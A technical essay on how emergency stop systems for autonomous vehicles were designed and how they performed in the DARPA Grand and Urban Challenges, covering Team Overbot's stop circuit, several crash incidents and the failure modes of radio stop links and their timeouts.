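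The closest thing to a reason for requiring both stops is in the form that every entrant had to complete, which asked teams to show that the manual switch would "prevent unexpected movement of the Vehicle once engaged". This wording concerns a vehicle that has already stopped and a person beside it who needs it to stay stopped. For a later underground contest, DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* describes three layers of stop that reduce risk to people, robots and the environment, but it does not explain what risks would remain with only a radio stop.

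The reasons that follow are inferences from the details of the rules, and DARPA did not state any of them as its own.

The most convincing explanation is that the rules brought people close to vehicles that were ready to move. In the April version, a team could repair and restart a vehicle by hand for 20 minutes after its departure signal if it had not yet cleared the start line, with other vehicles as little as 20 metres away. Teams had to recover broken-down vehicles from anywhere on the route. Every vehicle needed a neutral gear that was easy to reach, so people could move it out of the way, and DARPA expected that helicopters might have to land nearby. The Spanish instructions suggest that strangers might also come near the vehicles, since judges and team members would hardly have needed them.

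People in these positions needed a stop that nobody else could undo. A judge could release a normal-mode stop by radio, perhaps without seeing that someone had just walked up to the far side of the vehicle. The on-board switch put the vehicle into disable mode, and if a team followed DARPA's preference for latching, the radio could not take it out of that mode. This explanation fits the question about unexpected movement better than any other.

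Testing is a weaker reason for requiring the on-board switch. DARPA planned to hand over its radio units only after applications closed on 14 October 2003. Until it did, a team that did no more than the April rules required would have had only the on-board switch to stop its vehicle. But DARPA left testing entirely to the teams, so it may not have had this in mind.

The rules give little support for the idea that DARPA wanted the on-board switch as a backup in case the radio failed on a runaway vehicle. Stopping on loss of link already covers most radio failures. If the receiver stuck in the "go" state, a switch with its own wiring could help, but only if someone could reach it, and DARPA required it to be reachable only at speeds up to walking pace. If a vehicle failed to stop on command, DARPA reserved the right to take "any measures necessary" and warned teams that their vehicles might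 be damaged.

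## How one Grand Challenge team built its stop circuit

DARPA's rules set out what a stop had to achieve and left most of the wiring to the teams. Team Overbot later published its working notes, which are detailed enough to follow a stop from the red button to the brakes. Its vehicle, the Overbot, was a Polaris Ranger, a petrol-engined off-road vehicle with six driven wheels, four of which had hydraulic brakes. It weighed about 1,900 pounds (860 kg), and the team limited it to 40 mph.

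John Nagle wrote most of the notes. In *Vehicle issues*, Nagle (2003) argued early on that cutting the engine would not be enough, because the vehicle had to stop and stay stopped, even on a hill. The Ranger's centrifugal clutch grips only when the engine turns fast enough, so with the engine off, the vehicle is effectively in neutral and only the brakes can hold it.

### Three conditions for computer control

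*Emergency stop system* (Nagle, October 2003) describes a circuit that lets the computer control the vehicle only while three conditions hold. All three red buttons on the body must be released, the radio receiver must hold one relay closed, and the computer must hold another relay closed. Each condition has its own green light, so anyone can see which one is missing. A dashboard switch must also be set to computer control.

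When all this is in place, current flows into a line that Nagle labelled AUTO ENABLE. The line powers an electromagnet in the throttle, and the computer cannot open the throttle without it. The line also powers the main relay, K1, which enables the ignition and connects the brake motor to the electronic controller used for ordinary braking.

The computer's relay lets the driving software call for the same stop as a person. But a program can freeze with its output still switched on, the weakness that N.A.G.L.F.A.R.E.'s radio stop had. Team Overbot's *The steering and brake hardware* describes how the version the team built deals with this. A watchdog device in the relay box triggers the stop unless its input changes every 200 milliseconds. One of the main computers produces these changes and sends them through the brake controller, so the stop also triggers if that controller crashes. Nagle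 (2004), in *Steering and brake servo control*, put the required rate at roughly ten changes a second, which leaves some margin for a late one.

The watchdog cannot tell whether the software is driving well, so people still need the buttons and the radio.

### From the relays to the brakes

If any of the three conditions fails, AUTO ENABLE loses power. The throttle magnet releases and the throttle falls to idle. K1 returns to its unpowered position, opening the ignition circuit and stopping the engine. K1 also disconnects the brake motor from its controller and connects it directly to the vehicle's battery. The motor applies the brakes until a pressure switch in the hydraulic line opens, by which point the brakes should be locked. A self-resetting circuit breaker protects against overload.

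The team had good reason to leave the controller out of this path. Its original motor controllers overheated and smoked when they drove larger motors. Team Overbot's *DARPA Grand Challenge 2005 Technical Paper* (2005) gives this as part of the reason the team withdrew from the 2004 race. The replacements could handle the current, but *Galil controller isolation/conversion board* (Nagle, 2004) records that electrical noise crashed them repeatedly. Some of that noise came from the brake motor, so a stop that depended on the controller could have failed just as the motor came under heavy load.

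The team reported that the brake motor could start braking within 200 milliseconds. If a computer freezes, the watchdog may take another 200 milliseconds to detect the failure. At 40 mph, the vehicle travels about 7 metres in those 400 milliseconds.

### Parts without a backup

Nagle listed four parts the brake needs in an emergency stop: the motor unit that applies it, K1, the pressure switch and the circuit breaker. None had a backup, and he left open whether that was good enough.

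He was least worried about K1. The relay needs power to stay in the driving position, so the most common faults, such as a burned-out coil or a broken wire, make it drop back and apply the brakes. But contacts that carry heavy current can weld together, and a relay stuck in the driving position would leave the ignition on and the battery disconnected from the brake. Nagle wanted a high-quality relay with silver contacts because K1 had to handle a lot of power.

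The pressure switch concerned him more. He did not say how it might fail, but the wiring suggests why it matters. If the switch sticks closed, the motor keeps pushing after the brakes have locked, which wastes power but holds the vehicle. If it sticks open, no current from the battery reaches the motor. K1 has already disconnected the controller, so pressing the emergency stop would prevent the computer from applying brakes it could otherwise have used.

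Nagle considered leaving the switch out. The motor would then push until it stalled, and the breaker would repeatedly cut the current, cool and reconnect. He expected this to work, and he would have accepted a flat battery after every long stop to remove a part that could prevent the vehicle from stopping. But the team kept the switch in the vehicle it built.

The circuit has some redundancy because the throttle magnet takes its power directly from AUTO ENABLE, not through K1, so the throttle falls to idle even if K1 sticks. The vehicle would then slow down by itself on level ground, and a working computer could still brake. On a descent with no working brake, the vehicle could keep rolling or speed up.

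The brake cable and the battery also belong on the list. The motor pulls the brake through the cable, so it can't apply the brake if the cable snaps. A break in the battery's supply would release the throttle and stop the engine, as a fail-safe design should, but it would also leave the brake motor without the power to apply the brake. Team Caltech's gas spring and the spring-applied parking brake on the Embry-Riddle car protect against this loss of power.

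Parking could also drain the battery. If a slow brake fluid leak lowered the pressure, the switch closed and the motor pushed again. If the brake cylinder reached the end of its travel, the motor stalled and the breaker cycled until the battery was flat. Nagle advised switching the battery off whenever the vehicle was parked.

### Two triggers, one brake

The red buttons and the radio stop can each remove power from AUTO ENABLE, and they share every part from there to the brakes. Having two ways to trigger the stop protects against a dead transmitter, a stuck radio relay or a broken button, but not against a welded K1, a pressure switch stuck open, a failed brake motor or a snapped cable.

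Some invented numbers show how much the shared parts limit the benefit of a second trigger. Suppose the radio stop and the button each fail once in 100 uses, and the shared parts fail once in 1,000. A vehicle with only the radio stop would fail to halt about 1.1% of the time. Adding the button would lower that to about 0.11%, if the two triggers fail independently. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared parts, so a third trigger would lower it only to about 0.10%, and the money would be better spent on a second brake.

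The calculation also assumes that someone can reach a button. At 40 mph nobody can, so adding buttons leaves the risk at 1.1%. During tests, someone always had a finger on the radio stop's red button. The team also never let the vehicle drive itself with a person on board, although Nagle had expected in January 2003 that everyone would probably try it.

Ordinary driving exercises some of the shared parts, including the brake motor and its cable. The path from the battery through K1, the breaker and the pressure switch is used only in an emergency stop, so a fault there can stay hidden. Nagle expected that the stop circuit would usually have locked the brakes before the computers took over. Loose brakes at that point would reveal a failure in the path, if someone checked.

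### What a lost radio link should do

In his January 2003 note, Nagle distinguished "freeze", a controlled stop, from "kill", which cuts all power at once. He thought a lost link should probably cause a freeze, because the vehicle following the Overbot might simply have fallen behind and the rules allowed a restart. He also wanted every freeze to turn into a kill after several seconds, so that a person could always press freeze safely. An immediate kill might cause trouble if the vehicle was in a difficult spot.

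Team Overbot's September 2003 technical paper kept the two commands but did not mention the automatic kill. A month later, Nagle's circuit handled a lost link differently.

| | September paper: freeze or lost link | September paper: kill | October circuit: any trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | throttle to idle, engine may stop later | ignition and fuel pump off | throttle to idle, ignition off |
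| Brakes | computer brakes hard | battery drives them to full lock | battery drives them to full pressure |
| Computers | keep running and steering | lose power | keep their power |
| Restart without a person at the vehicle | yes, in 30 seconds to 2 minutes | no | apparently yes, once all three conditions hold again |

The freeze in the September paper has advantages on a desert track. The computer can brake as hard as the ground allows while steering round a bend, and the engine, which Nagle described as surprisingly hard to start, can keep running. But the freeze works only if the software detects the lost signal and acts on it, and by then the person following can no longer intervene. Nagle's January plan for an automatic kill would have covered a software failure, but only after a delay of several seconds.

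The team built the October circuit so that a lost radio signal trips the same relay box as a red button. The radio relay opens and the vehicle stops whatever the software does. This makes the stop harder and may make the restart slow each time the link drops, but it seems the better choice for a vehicle that may have people near it.

Because the October circuit leaves the computers on, they can still steer during the stop. By 2005, the software planned a new path every tenth of a second, typically 10 to 25 metres long, and kept the speed low enough to stop within it. In an emergency stop, the vehicle finished the last planned path. Full brake pressure can interfere with steering, because front wheels that lock on loose ground slide straight ahead whichever way they point.

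According to Team Overbot's *Quick links*, an index of its documents, a DARPA note of 5 November 2003 called the technical paper "completely acceptable". Nagle had last revised his circuit, which was rather different from the paper's, ten days earlier, so DARPA's approval did not settle which design the team would use. Only a test of the finished vehicle could have shown what it did when the link dropped.

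### Walking up to a stopped vehicle

DARPA asked how the on-board switch would prevent unexpected movement, a question that matters most once a vehicle has stopped. Team Overbot answered that pressing any of its three buttons would start the same sequence as a radio kill and stop the engine immediately.

A stationary Overbot could start moving again in several ways. Under the September paper, it would move off by itself when the radio signal came back or when a judge released the freeze. It could also stop because of a software fault and then recover. In August 2003, *Restart and recovery* (Nagle, 2003) called for some program failures to cause an emergency stop and a reboot, and for others to cause a controlled stop and a restart. By 2005, the failure of any program shut down and restarted the whole system, and the vehicle then continued its mission from where it stood. Someone who walked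 up after such a failure might have thought the Overbot had broken down when it was about to drive away.

The vehicle's yellow lights kept flashing after a freeze and went out after a kill, and its horn sounded for five seconds before it moved. A person can walk nearly 7 metres in that time, which is enough for someone standing beside the vehicle to get clear but little help to someone lying underneath it.

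While any button is pressed in, the computer cannot get control of the throttle, even if the radio signal returns, a judge releases the stop or the software restarts. The person in danger decides when to release the button. Factory maintenance workers get similar protection by putting their own padlock on a machine's power switch.

Until a person walking towards the Overbot can reach a stop button, their safety depends on the radio stop or on the vehicle being unable to move. The safest sequence is therefore to stop the vehicle by radio, walk up to it and press a button.

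The team's written procedures followed only part of this sequence. The University of California, Santa Cruz took over the vehicle in November 2005, and Kwitman and Woodruff (2006), in *Overbot Documentation*, told users to press PAUSE on the radio stop before approaching, then switch to manual at the panel beside the steering wheel, which cuts the computer off from the throttle. Neither step involves a red button. Until the switch is moved, someone leaning into the vehicle relies on nobody pressing RUN. The risk is small if that person is carrying the transmitter and larger if a colleague has it.

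Starting the vehicle created the same risk. The handover instructions in *State of the Overbot* (Nagle, 2005) had the user set the radio stop to "paused", move the dashboard switch to automatic, reset the software, stand clear and then select "run". For a while, a person was within arm's reach of the vehicle while its software was active and only a radio command held it still. Keeping a red button pressed until the last moment would have removed this risk with almost no extra effort.

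The towing instructions told the crew to press a red button, attach the towing vehicle and then reach inside to release the brakes. But Nagle's October circuit lets a person release the brakes from the dashboard only when all three buttons are out. A tow crew would have had to reset the button before releasing the brakes and rely on manual mode to keep the computer from driving.

Releasing a button at the wrong time could also be dangerous. Nagle described no separate reset, so if the radio and computer relays were still closed, releasing the last button would apparently return control to the computer at once, contrary to ISO's principle on resets. The engine would still have to start, and the brake controller was programmed to hold the brakes on at first in case the vehicle was on a hill. Both delays help, but they depend on the computer or its controllers working properly.

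In 2006, the students at Santa Cruz added a box that handled this better. It started the vehicle's generator automatically, cranking it for about three seconds at a time until it ran. A signal from the kill switch stopped the cranking, and the box would not try again until someone had switched the whole system off and on.

### Faults at the 2005 qualifying event

On 6 October 2005, DARPA eliminated the Overbot from the qualifying event at the California Speedway for the second race. *2005 National Qualification Event recap* (Nagle, 2005) reported two faults in the stop equipment.

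During the opening ceremony, diodes in the stop relay box burnt out, as they had before. A diode lets current flow one way only, and these let the box draw power from either the vehicle's battery or its generator without one feeding the other. The team had used a part sold as a "10 amp dual diode", which turned out to contain two 5-amp diodes, each able to carry 5 amps only half the time. When one power source supplied the whole load, a single diode had to carry it. Nagle replaced them with two 12-amp diodes bolted to the metal case.

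Nagle did not explain what the vehicle would have done if the diodes had failed while it was driving. If they stopped conducting, the relays would lose power and trigger a stop. The brake motor would still apply the brakes if it had its own line to the battery, as in the October 2003 circuit. But relay coils draw little current, so the diodes were probably also supplying something that drew more. If that was the brake motor, the same fault could have triggered the stop and disabled the brakes. The second power source guarded against a flat battery, but it made both sources depend on the diodes.

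The other fault ended the team's second attempt at the course, when the engine quit after the first fast section. Nagle attributed this to an apparent false trip of the relay that kills the engine, and the team tightened the relay's connections. If he was right, a loose wire on a vibrating vehicle had caused the false stop.

The other runs ended for reasons outside the relay box. On the first, someone had unplugged a laptop without closing its connection to the vehicle. An hour later the connection timed out, which shut down the driving software, and the Overbot stopped in the open between two speed sections. Nagle did not record which part of the system stopped it, but the watchdog in the relay box was meant to handle this kind of failure. The later runs ended with position errors and a software restart after which the vehicle could not continue.

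Nagle reported no case at the event in which the Overbot failed to stop, but five incomplete runs by a slow, cautious vehicle are weak evidence that its brakes would have worked in a real emergency. He blamed inadequate testing for the team's result and named the diode problem as one of three that had used up the team's last weeks.

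## Vehicles that drove toward people or barriers in the DARPA races

None of the Overbot's faults at the 2005 qualifying event endangered anyone. In DARPA's races, though, several vehicles drove at spectators, barriers or each other. Officials tried to stop them by radio, but some of the commands came too late.

### Palos Verdes, 2004: a swerve towards the grandstands

Palos Verdes High School, near Los Angeles, entered a modified Honda Acura MDX SUV in the 2004 race. According to Popular Science's *DARPA’s Debacle in the Desert*, the team accidentally erased its operating system during the week of qualifying. The team's best run ended against a parked car that DARPA had put on the track as an obstacle.

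On race day the car lurched right as soon as it started and headed for the grandstands, which were full of reporters, until DARPA pressed the E-stop. Officials let the team make quick software changes and try again. This time the car swung hard left and knocked over a concrete guard two and a half feet high before DARPA could stop it.

Popular Science gives no speed or distance for either attempt. DARPA reported only that the vehicle hit a wall in the start area, and the Los Angeles Times' *Contest Ends in Fall of the Machines* says it went straight from the start line into a retaining wall within a few seconds. Both accounts probably refer to the second attempt. The swerve towards the grandstands is the better evidence for the radio stop, but it comes from one magazine account.

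The judge had little time to react. Suppose the car accelerated from a standstill at 3 m/s² and could brake at 5 m/s². It would have stopped about 5 metres from where it began if the judge took 1.5 seconds to react, and about 22 metres away if the judge took 3 seconds. Doubling the delay quadruples the distance because the car keeps gaining speed until the judge reacts.

At that acceleration, the car would have passed walking pace in under half a second and been moving faster than most people can run soon after one second. DARPA required the on-board switch to be safe to press only at speeds up to walking pace, so it would have helped only someone whose hand was already on it.

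The second attempt is stronger evidence of the radio stop's limits. The judge had just watched the same car swerve and was almost certainly paying attention, yet the car reached the concrete before the judge could stop it. When a barrier or a crowd is a few seconds from the start line, even an alert person may be too slow.

The judges also had to decide whether to stop a vehicle that swerved. According to Route Fifty's *Online Extra*, the crews following the robots could pause or shut them off if they endangered people or wildlife. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, said beforehand that a vehicle that decided to go over a ravine would go over it. Strange driving alone was therefore no reason to stop a vehicle, and there was plenty of it. Of the 13 vehicles that started, four got no farther than the start area, including one that wandered seemingly at random until the judges disqualified it.

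### Alice, 2005: over a barrier towards the press

Reporters were again in a vehicle's path on 8 October 2005, when Caltech's van, Alice, left the course of the second race. Murray, Burdick and colleagues (2005), in *DARPA Technical Paper*, describe Alice as a Ford E-350 whose E-stop accepted commands from DARPA's equipment or the team's remote control. The driving software could also trigger a pause.

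Cremean, a member of the team, reconstructed the crash minute by minute in a thesis. Alice left the start line at 9:03 a.m. About four minutes later, two mid-range laser scanners failed and would not reset. Half an hour into the race, the van passed under high-voltage power lines, which interfered with its satellite positioning. It stopped to correct its position estimate, but its software accepted the new estimate too early, and the van drove on beside a row of concrete barriers.

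The software calculated that Alice was driving due south, straight down the course, but the van was pointing about 8 degrees to the right. It sped up and struck a barrier at 6.3 m/s (14 mph), 32 minutes after the start. Rasmussen, Stewart and colleagues, in *Alice*, put the distance covered by then at about 8 miles. Gillula (2006), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Real-Time Mapping on an Unmanned Ground Vehicle*, blames the failed scanners more than Cremean does, because Alice did not slow down after they failed.

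DARPA sent a pause command at almost the same moment as the impact. The collision also damaged the power steering, and the driving software detected the fault and ordered its own pause. Alice went over the barrier and up an embankment towards a press area. University of Florida's *UF robot car, though not a winner, turns in exciting performance* (2005) reports that the van stopped a few feet short of a chain-link fence with reporters and photographers behind it. Tom's Hardware's *Stanford's Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge 2005* (2005), a running report from the race, estimates from a photograph that the van came within 10 feet of the media.

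It is hard to say how much the radio stop helped. Either pause could have halted the van, and the barrier and the slope must have slowed it too. A van braking at 5 m/s² from the impact speed needs about 4 metres to stop, so the radio command alone would probably have stopped it within a similar distance on flat ground with no barrier. Cremean does not give the distance Alice covered after the impact.

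To stop Alice short of the barrier at that speed, the chase crew had to notice the fault while the van was still about 13 metres away, allowing for the usual second and a half of human delay. At an angle of 8 degrees, the van was then less than 2 metres to the side of the point where it would hit. The crew was watching it drive slightly off line along a row of concrete barriers, and had to realise by then that it would not correct itself. To the Florida team, standing nearby, the van seemed to turn right suddenly, but according to the logs it had been pointing the wrong way for about five seconds.

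Nobody could have reached an on-board switch on a van moving at 14 mph. The people closest to the van when it stopped were behind a fence in front of it, so they would have had to move towards the danger to reach a switch.

The pause left Alice's computers running. After the van stopped, the software recalculated the van's position, moved the estimate by about 9.5 metres and correctly placed it outside the course. DARPA then sent the disable command. This mattered for the recovery crew because Alice also had a mode, which the team called "Lone Ranger", for pushing through an obstacle that had stopped it. If the van had only been paused, the crew would have had to rely on nobody releasing the pause.

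Officials also used the radio to protect the crew from other vehicles, pausing Florida's entry and others while a truck removed the van. TerraMax, the Oshkosh truck, waited about 100 yards away because the road was too narrow for it to pass. Officials could not have done this with buttons on the vehicles, because they had to hold several robots at once, some of them out of sight of the wreck.

### A truck that kept its last command

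The Golem Group's truck, Golem 2, failed differently in the same race. Daily Bruin (2005) reported that it ran out of computer memory and shut down its driving software, but kept following the software's last command, to accelerate through a two-degree turn. The truck left the ground while the judges and a professional off-road racer tried to keep up. A team member said that it eventually stopped and that its battery broke, so it is unclear whether a judge's command, the battery or the terrain ended the run.

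DARPA's rules allowed a vehicle to rely on its driving software to carry out a pause command. If this truck did, a pause would have been the wrong command, and only disable mode would have been reliable. The judge had to know or guess this while chasing a truck that was still speeding up, which was hard because, from behind, a robot whose program has stopped running can look much like one following a bad route.

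### The 2007 Urban Challenge

In DARPA's third race, on 3 November 2007, eleven full-size autonomous vehicles drove round the streets of a closed air base in Victorville, California, together with cars driven by people. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues explain in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (2008) that a chase vehicle followed each robot, and that the chase driver could pause the robot by radio or, in extreme cases, disable it.

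One account lists seven collisions or close calls between robots over about six hours of racing. The robots involved included MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet.

| Time into race | What happened | What DARPA did | Contact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet pulled out to pass a stopped robot as XAV-250 and then Ben came towards it | Paused Skynet and XAV-250, then Skynet again | No |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben moved into a lane where Knight Rider had stopped | Paused Ben | No |
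| 2 h | Caroline turned across Talos's path | Paused both, after Talos had begun an emergency stop | No |
| 3 h | Caroline and Talos drove towards each other | Paused both, after contact | Yes |
| 4 h | Talos swerved to avoid Odin | Nothing | No |
| 4 h 30 min | Talos turned in front of Skynet | Paused Talos 0.4 seconds before contact | Yes |
| 5 h 20 min | Talos turned across Ben's path | No pause reported | No |

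In the second incident, DARPA's pause helped create the danger. Knight Rider had merged in front of Ben, leaving no room for its own chase vehicle, which had to follow Ben. To reunite the two, DARPA paused Knight Rider as soon as it had moved into the right-hand lane, expecting Ben to pass on the left. But Ben had already checked that the right-hand lane was clear and begun to move into it. Pausing Ben as well prevented a collision. Because a stopped vehicle is an obstacle in traffic, the person pressing the button has to watch for vehicles coming up behind it.

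The chase drivers did not entirely trust a paused robot either. When DARPA paused Skynet in the oncoming lane, Ben's chase driver mounted the kerb to keep clear of it, although Ben had shown that there was room to pass on the road.

### The collision between Talos and Skynet

Talos, a Land Rover, came up behind Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe, at a junction where Skynet had been stopping, starting and reversing because its sensors had misread nearby concrete barriers as blocking its way. Talos should have queued behind it, but a mapping bug made the lane appear three metres wider than it was, so Talos planned a path around Skynet on the left.

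Talos then treated Skynet as a fixed object, because its software classified anything slower than 3 m/s that way and Skynet was creeping forward at about half that speed. Skynet ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane boundary that Skynet's software had drawn. When Talos turned right to line up with the road ahead, it cut in front of Skynet.

According to the vehicle logs, Talos was moving at about 2 m/s when its motion planner found its path blocked, 550 milliseconds before impact. DARPA's pause came 150 milliseconds later, when the car was already coasting. Talos was still moving at 1.5 m/s when the two cars touched, and it came to rest 750 milliseconds after that. These figures imply that it travelled roughly 0.7 metres between the pause and the contact and about half a metre more before it stopped. The impact pushed Talos about 0.3 metres. Both cars suffered only scrapes and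 finished the race.

Talos took a little over a second to stop after the pause command, which came less than half a second before the impact. If the command had come three-quarters of a second earlier, Talos might have stopped by the time the cars met. Skynet would still have been moving towards it, and a different chase driver supervised Skynet. Stopping two robots that are approaching each other can therefore require two people to recognise the danger at the same time.

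Talos was moving at 2 m/s, slow enough for a person to jog alongside and press a stop button. But that person would have been in a junction between two cars about to collide. The race kept people out of such places, which is why the chase drivers had radios.

### Alertness and reaction time

The stop came too late to prevent contact in four incidents: the second Palos Verdes attempt, Alice's crash and the two collisions involving Talos. No account attributes the delay to a slow or broken radio link. Operators took time to see the problem, recognise it and press the stop button, so a faster radio would have changed little.

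How quickly a person recognises a fault depends on how it looks. A car that swerves from the start line towards a crowd is obviously faulty. Alice, by contrast, was only slightly off line beside a row of barriers, and Talos, according to Fletcher and colleagues, seemed to be completing a successful pass until it turned in. A supervisor who presses the stop at every odd movement will halt the robots constantly, but waiting for certainty may leave only half a second to act.

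Software reacts faster than a person when it detects a problem. In both of Talos's collisions, its software detected that the path was blocked before DARPA paused the vehicle. But the software on the Palos Verdes car did not stop it from heading for the grandstands, and Skynet drove into the oncoming lane because its rules allowed it to pass a queue that wasn't moving. In the last two cases, only a person outside the vehicle saw a reason to stop it. The radio stop is useful largely because it covers such faults, which a person will miss if they rely on the robot's own emergency braking to show when something is wrong.

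The supervisors' attention was also divided. In 2007 the chase-vehicle driver supervised the robot while steering a car through a junction full of other robots. For its Warthog robot, Clearpath advises having one person drive and another hold the stop. Adding a passenger to hold the transmitter would have been easy.

Most of a supervisor's day passed without incident. Talos was involved in five of the seven listed incidents, so its chase driver was regularly reminded of what could go wrong. Odin was involved in one, and four of the eleven robots were in none. Someone who has followed a robot for hours without trouble is probably slower to doubt it than the judge who had just seen the Palos Verdes car swerve.

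Pausing a robot early could also hurt its race result. In 2005 the officials subtracted pauses from a robot's time (Los Angeles Times, 2005), but some teams complained to Tom's Hardware that a vehicle still lost time speeding up again. DARPA paused Stanford's Stanley, the eventual winner of the $2 million prize, several times to keep it from running into the back of a Carnegie Mellon vehicle. Knowing that a pause could affect the result gives a judge a small reason to hold off, though no account suggests that any judge did so when people were in danger.

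### Incidents that nobody saw

These accounts probably make the radio stop look better than it was. DARPA counted more than 330 accredited media representatives at the 2004 qualifying event and race, and most of the race's best-known failures happened in front of their grandstand. In the desert, usually only the people in the chase vehicle saw what happened. If a judge had to press the button twice to stop the vehicle, and it hit nothing more serious than a bush, nobody had much reason to write about it.

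Even the published accounts leave out details. DARPA's report on the 2004 race does not mention that the Palos Verdes car had headed for the grandstands. Cremean gives Alice's speed at impact to one decimal place but does not mention the reporters in front of the vehicle. The timing of the Talos and Skynet collision is unusually well documented because both cars survived with their logs and the two teams analysed the logs together.

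In 2005 the teams could do little to check the emergency stop themselves. DARPA lent each team a sealed receiver. Stanford's members believed it recorded the time spent in run and pause modes, but they told Tom's Hardware that they could not open it or download its data. A team could therefore see from its own logs when its vehicle began to brake, but not when the judge had pressed the button.

On Alice's third qualifying run, a short circuit in the E-stop wiring paused the van several times. The fault appears in Cremean's table of results because it delayed the team. A fault that blocked the pause command would not have delayed that run, and the team would have learned of it only when someone needed to stop the van.

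## Radio links designed for emergency stops, and how they fail

A radio stop depends on its link, although no account of the DARPA races attributes a late stop to the link. A faulty link can halt a vehicle that is in no danger, as the short circuit in Alice's stop wiring did. It can also leave a vehicle running after someone has pressed the button, which is far worse.

### Distance, obstacles and flat batteries

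Radio signals weaken with distance, and much faster when something is in the way. Conductix's *RADIOSAFE Series Wireless emergency stop system* (2020), the manual for an industrial radio stop, gives an average range of 400 metres in open space and 150 metres in a typical factory. The rescue robot in *Athena* has a home-made radio stop that cost less than €90. It reaches over 70 metres in the open but only about 20 metres past obstacles. IGVC requires a range of 100 feet, or about 30 metres, so the robot's stop would probably pass in an empty car park but might fail with a building in the way.

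Which materials block a radio signal depends on its frequency. Cattron, which makes radio controls for factories and mills, says that signals around 900 MHz pass through glass, plastics, dry wood, dry concrete, fog and rain, but not readily through trees, earth, water, aluminium or people. An operator who turns away from the vehicle while holding the transmitter against their chest therefore blocks their own signal.

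More range is not always useful. Torc Robotics' *SafeStop Wireless Emergency Stop System* (2019) gives a range of up to six miles with a clear line of sight, but nobody can judge from that distance whether a vehicle is about to hit something. Conductix tells operators to keep an uninterrupted view of the machine. If the operator moves around, extra receivers can extend the range instead. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and colleagues, 2024) describes a portable stop switch that keeps working as it moves from one wireless cell of a factory to the next.

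Other radios can drown out the signal. Anyone may use the 900 MHz band in the United States without a licence, so Cattron's equipment shares it with cordless phones, data links and stock-control devices, and must tolerate their interference as a condition of using the band. At a competition, the radios of every team on the site are another possible source of interference.

Flat batteries are easier to foresee. Conductix's transmitter flashes a warning when its charge drops below 10%, which leaves the operator less than 15 minutes. The transmitter's red button does nothing while it is charging, so the manual tells installers to put the charger where nobody can see the button, because someone might run to it in an emergency.

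### When a bad link looks healthy

Most of these failures keep messages from reaching the receiver, and a receiver with a keepalive then stops the vehicle. Failures are more dangerous when the receiver still picks up a signal, because it may not stop the vehicle.

The simplest receivers listen for a carrier, the steady radio wave that a transmitter uses to send its messages, and stop the vehicle when the carrier disappears. But any transmitter on the same frequency produces a carrier. If the battery in an operator's transmitter dies while another team is testing a radio on the same channel, the receiver still detects a carrier, so the vehicle keeps going and the operator's stop button has no effect.

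Putting an address in each message prevents most such mistakes. Conductix pairs its transmitter and receiver by frequency and by one of 65,536 identity codes. Cattron's *Safe-E-Stop Personal Safety System User Guide* describes a receiver that checks the address and then a 16-bit checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message and used to detect corruption. Random noise would match the checksum about once in 65,536 tries, and it would also have to match the address.

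The address in a message does not show when the transmitter sent it. When the channel is busy, wireless networks hold messages in a queue. If the channel carries slightly less than the transmitter sends, the queue grows, and messages keep arriving at a steady rate but each is a little older than the last. Once the queue is two seconds long, a stop command waits behind two seconds of "keep going" messages. A vehicle at 40 mph covers about 36 metres in that time.

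In the project described in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024), operators had to hold down a button to make a robot move, and releasing it was supposed to stop the motors at once. In early testing, a robot went out of range just before it received the STOP command, and its motor controller kept carrying out the last message it had received. The paper therefore recommends discarding old, unprocessed commands. A hold-to-run button protects people only if the robot also stops when it receives no messages.

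### Requests and replies

A two-way link can deal with both false carriers and old messages. The vehicle sends a numbered request, and the transmitter replies with the same number and the position of its stop button. Cattron's system is similar in that the receiver polls each handset in turn, and the handset must return the poll.

Numbering alone would not reveal delays if messages travelled only one way, because messages delayed in a queue still carry rising numbers and each would look new. In a two-way exchange, the vehicle can compare the number in the reply with the number of its latest request, since a reply to request 42 cannot be older than request 42.

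Suppose a vehicle travelling at 40 mph sends a request every 100 milliseconds and stops after 500 milliseconds without a valid reply. Each reply arrives 10 milliseconds after its request, which a Wi-Fi link can usually manage. The vehicle sends request 41 at time zero. At 10 milliseconds it receives a reply indicating that nobody has pressed the button, and the timer restarts. It sends request 42 at 100 milliseconds, and the timer restarts again when the reply arrives at 110.

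Suppose the link fails at 120 milliseconds. Requests 43 to 47 go unanswered, and at 610 milliseconds the timer runs out and the stop begins. The vehicle has travelled nearly 9 metres since the link failed, and on the braking figures used earlier it needs another 32 metres to stop. At 5 mph, it would have travelled about 1.1 metres between the link failure and the start of the stop.

If the link is working, pressing the button sends a stop message immediately, without waiting for the timeout. At 40 mph, a 10-millisecond delay adds only about 18 centimetres of travel. The timeout matters when the link and the driving software fail together, or when the link fails first and the operator finds out by pressing the button.

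With the two-second queue, the reply to request 43 would arrive at about the time the vehicle sent request 63. A receiver that accepts only replies to the last two or three requests would reject that reply, let the timer run out and stop the vehicle.

The two ends of a stop link check each other's messages, so they can share a radio with steering commands and other data if messages normally arrive well before the timeout. The stop circuit on the vehicle can still be separate from the driving computer. Sharing avoids the need for a second radio, but heavy traffic such as video can delay the replies and cause false stops. The device in ARA's *Emergency Stop* avoids this by using a radio that is independent of the vehicle's other equipment.

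### How long to wait

The table compares the false stops and the distance travelled for three timeouts. It assumes ten exchanges a second, of which one in ten fails at random.

| Timeout | Failures in a row needed to stop the vehicle | False stops | Distance travelled at 40 mph before the stop begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 3 | about 32 an hour | 5.4 m |
| 500 ms | 5 | about 1 every 3 hours | 8.9 m |
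| 1 second | 10 | almost none | 17.9 m |

Sending messages more often can work better than lengthening the timeout. With 20 exchanges a second and a 300-millisecond timeout, six in a row have to fail to trigger a stop, which would happen about once every 15 hours. The vehicle would still travel only 5.4 metres during the timeout. Torc's stop updates 20 times a second.

But real losses tend to come in clusters. If a vehicle passes behind a building for a second, every message sent in that second fails, however many there are. The remedies are a longer timeout, another antenna in a better position, or a second radio on a different frequency.

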